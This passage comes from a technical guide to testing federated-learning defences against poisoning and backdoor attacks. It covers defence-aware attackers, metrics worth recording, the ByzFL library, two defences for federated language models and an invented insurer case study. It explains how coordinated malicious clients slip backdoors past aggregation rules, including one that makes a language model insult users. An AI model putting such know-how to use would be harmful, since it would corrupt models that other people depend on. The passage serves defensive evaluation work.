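| $\hat f$ | shared | coordinated | Whether identical updates can pass for the honest group |
| $\hat f$ | shared | independent | Whether the defence handles attackers whose updates are only partly alike |
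| $\hat f$ | distinct | coordinated | Whether one adversary can escape by giving its clients different targets |
| $\hat f+1$ | shared | coordinated | How badly the defence fails just past its limit |

The test in the third row, where attackers share one objective, can't replace the others. It is a hard test for Krum but an easy one for FoolsGold, which failed in *BAGEL* only when each attacker had its own target. The adversary in *Act in Collusion* also coordinates clients with different targets, so a tester has to vary objectives and coordination separately.

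The table leaves out independent attackers with distinct objectives because they are usually the easiest case for rules that rely on a majority. An operator who wants to make a claim about rival attackers should add a test with them, but a good result on that test cannot replace any of the six in the table.

### Attackers who know the defence

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested defences against backdoor attackers who knew the aggregation rule, its settings and every honest update in the round. They designed attacks on thirteen defences and ran them against seven, using 20 clients and CIFAR-10. Each of the seven failed against one to four malicious clients, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed between 76% and 88%.

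FLAME, one of the seven, had completely removed a common backdoor in 2021. When the attackers knew about FLAME, two malicious clients out of 20 achieved a success rate of 56%, and eight achieved 98%. Eight of 20 is a minority, so the honest-majority assumption held throughout.

Fenaux and colleagues attribute these failures to the size of the malicious change. Robust rules and outlier detection stop only large changes, while fine-tuning the model on clean data removes only small ones. They therefore combined the two kinds of defense, and three of the combinations withstood eight malicious clients out of 20.

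"Withstood" here means that the backdoor's success rate stayed below 50%, the threshold Fenaux and colleagues use to count it as defeated. The rates for the three combinations were 14%, 27% and 36%. The combination with the 36% rate had allowed at most 4% against older attacks that ignore the defence, so testing with only those attacks would have understated the success rate of attackers who account for the defence by a factor of about nine.

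A stronger attack might exceed even the 36%. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on the robust rule is also the best attack on the combination, but no experiment can show that they found that attack. A report should therefore state what the attackers knew and how the tester searched for a strong attack.

### What to record

Chen, Zhao and colleagues warn against judging security by a single success rate at the end of training, because the result depends on the data, the model, heterogeneity and how stable the attack is over time. A fuller record includes:

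- **Ordinary accuracy**, with and without attackers, for the defence and for plain averaging. Accuracy for clients with unusual data belongs here too.
- **The success rate of each backdoor**, with and without its trigger. If a model gives the attacker's answer to 40% of inputs without the trigger, a rate of 42% with it means little.
- **Malicious updates accepted.** With 15 malicious clients per round, a defence that catches 95% of them still accepts about 750 malicious updates in 1,000 rounds.
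- **Honest clients rejected**, listed by client. A rejection rate of 2% does little harm if it falls on different clients each time, but it can also mean that the server always excludes the same 2%.
- **Results after the attackers leave.** The tester should continue training with honest clients only and keep measuring. In *Infighting in the Dark*, Li, Zhao and colleagues report an attack whose average success rate was still above 90% after 900 rounds.

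The median and similar rules do not accept or reject whole updates, so the tester can instead record the distance from the aggregate to the honest average, in standard deviations of the honest updates, and compare it with $\sqrt\kappa$.

Averaging over backdoors can conceal the most important result. Suppose three attackers each plant a backdoor in two systems:

| | Backdoor A | Backdoor B | Backdoor C | Mean |
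|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Second system | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A mean attack success rate of one third can describe a system in which one attacker controls the model's answer whenever the trigger appears, or one in which every attacker fails two times out of three. A report should therefore give each attacker's success rate, or at least the highest. Averages over repeated runs can mislead in the same way if a backdoor works fully in one run out of three.

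A small number of runs is also weak evidence about rare failures. If a defence fails in a share $r$ of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in $m$ runs is $(1-r)^m$. Five successful runs are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45%. The upper bound falls to 14% after 20 successful runs and to 5% after 59.

### How failures show themselves

Some defences collapse when the number of attackers passes a threshold. In Al-Masri's tests on photographs with ten clients, Multi-Krum's accuracy was 39% with three malicious clients, the most that Krum's condition allows, and 15% with four. Guessing gives 10%. Large differences between otherwise identical runs are an early sign of this failure, since some runs draw more attackers or reach the threshold sooner.

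Below the threshold, a small bias in every round can make the model drift. A single accuracy curve may look normal because the model is still improving, but more slowly than it should. The tester should repeat the run with the same seeds and no attackers, then plot the difference in accuracy. If the gap is half a point after 100 rounds, two points after 400 and still growing, the test has not run long enough to show the final damage.

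A working backdoor may not show up in ordinary accuracy. In experiments by Fenaux and colleagues, one malicious client out of 20 planted a backdoor that worked on 90% of triggered images despite norm bounding. Ordinary accuracy was 88%, compared with 83% for the attacked model without a defence. Only a test with triggered inputs can find this failure, and an operator who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't run that test on a live system. The simulation before deployment therefore has to include backdoors.

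### ByzFL

*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source Python library that saves an operator from writing all of this code. The library has the main aggregation rules, including Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians, and can apply mixing, bucketing or clipping before aggregating. One configuration file sets the number of clients, the data split, the attacks and the rules, and one command runs all the experiments.

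The library includes reversed updates, reversed labels and two attacks from 2019, one by Baruch and colleagues and one by Xie and colleagues. It also has versions of the 2019 attacks that try a range of strengths and choose the one that moves the aggregate farthest from the honest average. These versions simulate an attacker who knows the aggregation rule and the honest updates, though the strength that does the most damage in one round may not be the most damaging over a whole training run.

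ByzFL summarises the results in a grid, with the number of malicious clients on one axis and heterogeneity on the other. For each cell, it takes the highest accuracy the model reached during training under each attack, then reports the lowest. Reporting the worst attack is sensible, but using peak accuracy overstates robustness when accuracy later falls. A run that reaches 80% in round 100 and drops to 10% by round 500 counts as 80%. ByzFL also plots accuracy over time, and a report should include those curves.

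The attacks that González and colleagues name all aim to reduce accuracy, so a tester has to add backdoor attacks. In their example code, every malicious client sends the same vector, which covers coordinated attackers with a shared objective but not the other combinations of objectives and coordination. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is another starting point. It contains more than 32 attacks and defences, covers both poisoned data and manipulated updates, and works with three training algorithms.

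### Two tests on language models

Two defences from 2026 extend this work to language models. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of about seven billion parameters with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. Their server links clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8, describes each client by its position in the resulting network, and keeps the largest cluster if it contains more than half the clients.

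In *FedLNS*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch with 200 clients, of which 0% to 40% were malicious. The server checks only the normalisation layers, a small set of parameters that rescale signals inside the network. It compares each client's changes to these layers with the median of the latest changes from all clients seen so far. If the round's clients form two groups, it keeps the group closer to that median.

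| Part of the plan | FedGraph | FedLNS |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients per round | 1 to 4 of 10, fixed | Varies, 20 sampled from 200 |
| Shared objective | Yes, one backdoor task at a time | Yes, random wrong words as training targets |
| Distinct objectives | No | No |
| Attackers who know the defence | Discussed but not tested | Excluded |
| Heterogeneity | Five levels | Two levels |
| Backdoors | Five, with separate results | None |
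| Updates accepted and rejected | Reported | Not reported |
| After the attackers leave | Not tested | Not tested |

With four malicious clients and a task that makes the model insult users, FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious updates and rejected 2.3% of honest ones. All five backdoors had success rates of 0%. With three malicious clients, it caught only 17% of the updates carrying one of the backdoors. That backdoor worked 34% of the time, compared with 31% under plain averaging. The other four stayed at 0%, so the mean success rate across all five was 7%.

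Chen, Xu and colleagues summarise their results as success rates consistently below 10%, which is true of this mean but not of the backdoor that got past the defence. A test should also include runs with fewer attackers than the maximum, since here the defence did worse against three than against four.

There is little evidence that the fine-tuned models remain useful. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word or word fragment, and lower is better. Chen, Xu and colleagues report a perplexity of 353 with FedGraph and about 256,000 with plain averaging, but give no figure for training without an attack. They argue that attackers who hide by poisoning less data or using fewer clients also become less effective. They did not test attackers who give each client a different target, which would remove the similarity that FedGraph detects.

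In the FedLNS experiments, the malicious clients replaced every word the model should predict with a random one. They shared an objective but did not coordinate. With 40% of clients malicious, FedLNS had a perplexity of 1,282 on Wikipedia text, 3% higher than without attackers. The increase was 15% with FLAME and 28% with plain averaging. But perplexity was above 1,200 even without an attack, so these models had learned little, and the result may not hold for a useful model.

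Sampling makes this test harder than it would be if exactly 40% of the clients in every round were malicious. By the hypergeometric formula, about 23% of rounds had at least ten malicious clients among the 20. FedLNS can handle such rounds because its median covers many more clients than one round does, unlike the rules it was compared with. Li, Park and colleagues set Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean for a malicious share of 40%, or eight clients, but about 40% of rounds had more than eight. Part of FedLNS's advantage may therefore come from an estimate of $f$ that was too low for the other rules.

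They also reported each run at the point where its test loss was lowest, which can hide a later decline in performance. Neither study supports a claim about attackers with distinct objectives or attackers who know the defence.

### An assessment from start to finish

Suppose an insurer trains a model to sort photographs of damaged cars into ten repair categories. The clients are 1,000 independent garages, and the server samples 50 of them in each of 1,000 rounds. The garages, the pilot and the test results below are invented, but the probabilities and bounds follow from the formulas in earlier sections.

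**Number of attackers.** Every garage needs a business licence and a contract, so one attacker can't register hundreds of clients. Past audits found false claims at 4% of garages. Audits miss some fraud, so the insurer assumes 10%, or 100 garages. An average round then has five malicious clients, and the chance that at least one of the 1,000 rounds has more than 15 is 0.9%, so the insurer sets $\hat f=15$. If 20% of garages were malicious, about 27 rounds would exceed that limit, although honest clients would almost certainly still be the majority in all of them.

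**Objectives.** Garages earn more when the model chooses expensive repairs, so many could attack in the same direction without coordinating. Garages in the same chain could also coordinate their attacks, and a parts supplier might want the model to choose a different category for each kind of car.

Some garages repair mainly lorries or vintage cars, and their data differ from the rest, so the insurer chooses nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean. For $n=50$ and $f=15$, the trimmed mean alone has $\kappa\le7.9$, and adding mixing raises the proven bound to 30. Under this bound, the aggregate can lie up to $\sqrt{30}\approx5.5$ standard deviations from the honest average.

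In a pilot with 40 audited garages, the honest gradients have a variance of up to 4, and the squared average gradient at the start of training is 9. The bound on the final squared gradient is then $30\times4=120$. The model meets this bound even before training, so the theorem gives no useful information about the trained model, and the insurer has to rely on tests.

**Tests.** The insurer runs each of the six tests 20 times with attackers who know the defence. The first results show a backdoor that works on 62% of triggered photographs. The insurer owns 2,000 photographs that its own staff have labelled, so it adds a fine-tuning step and repeats every test. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any attack and the highest success rate of any single backdoor:

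| Malicious clients per round | Accuracy, first version | Backdoor, first version | Accuracy, with fine-tuning | Backdoor, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 1% | 88% | 1% |
| 1 | 89% | 4% | 88% | 2% |
| 15, shared, coordinated | 84% | 62% | 83% | 12% |
| 15, shared, independent | 86% | 21% | 85% | 5% |
| 15, distinct, coordinated | 85% | 38% | 84% | 8% |
| 16, shared, coordinated | 10% | not meaningful | 10% | not meaningful |

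The collapse at 16 happens because mixing averages the 35 nearest updates when only 34 are honest, so every average contains at least one malicious update of unlimited size. The insurer therefore saves the model regularly so it can return to an earlier version.

Two further checks affect the claim. A model trained only on the insurer's own 2,000 photographs reaches 70% accuracy, so the garages' data are worth having. For garages that repair mainly lorries, the defence lowers accuracy without attackers to 61%, from 74% with plain averaging.

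**The claim.** The evidence supports a statement like this one:

> In simulations with up to 15 malicious garages among the 50 in each round, accuracy stayed at or above 83%, compared with 88% without attackers. No tested backdoor worked on more than 12% of triggered photographs. The attackers knew the defence, and they had a shared objective in 20 runs and distinct objectives in another 20. If at most 100 of the 1,000 garages are malicious and the server samples at random, there is a 99% chance that no round includes more than 15 of them. If a round does include more, the model can fail completely. Accuracy is much lower for garages that repair mainly lorries. No proof guarantees the accuracy of the trained model.

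Shortening this to "robust against 30% malicious clients" would be wrong. The limit of 15 malicious garages out of 50 is 30% of a single round, but if 30% of all garages were malicious, more than 40% of rounds would exceed it. "Secure against backdoors" would also be wrong, because the insurer tested only certain triggers and attack methods.
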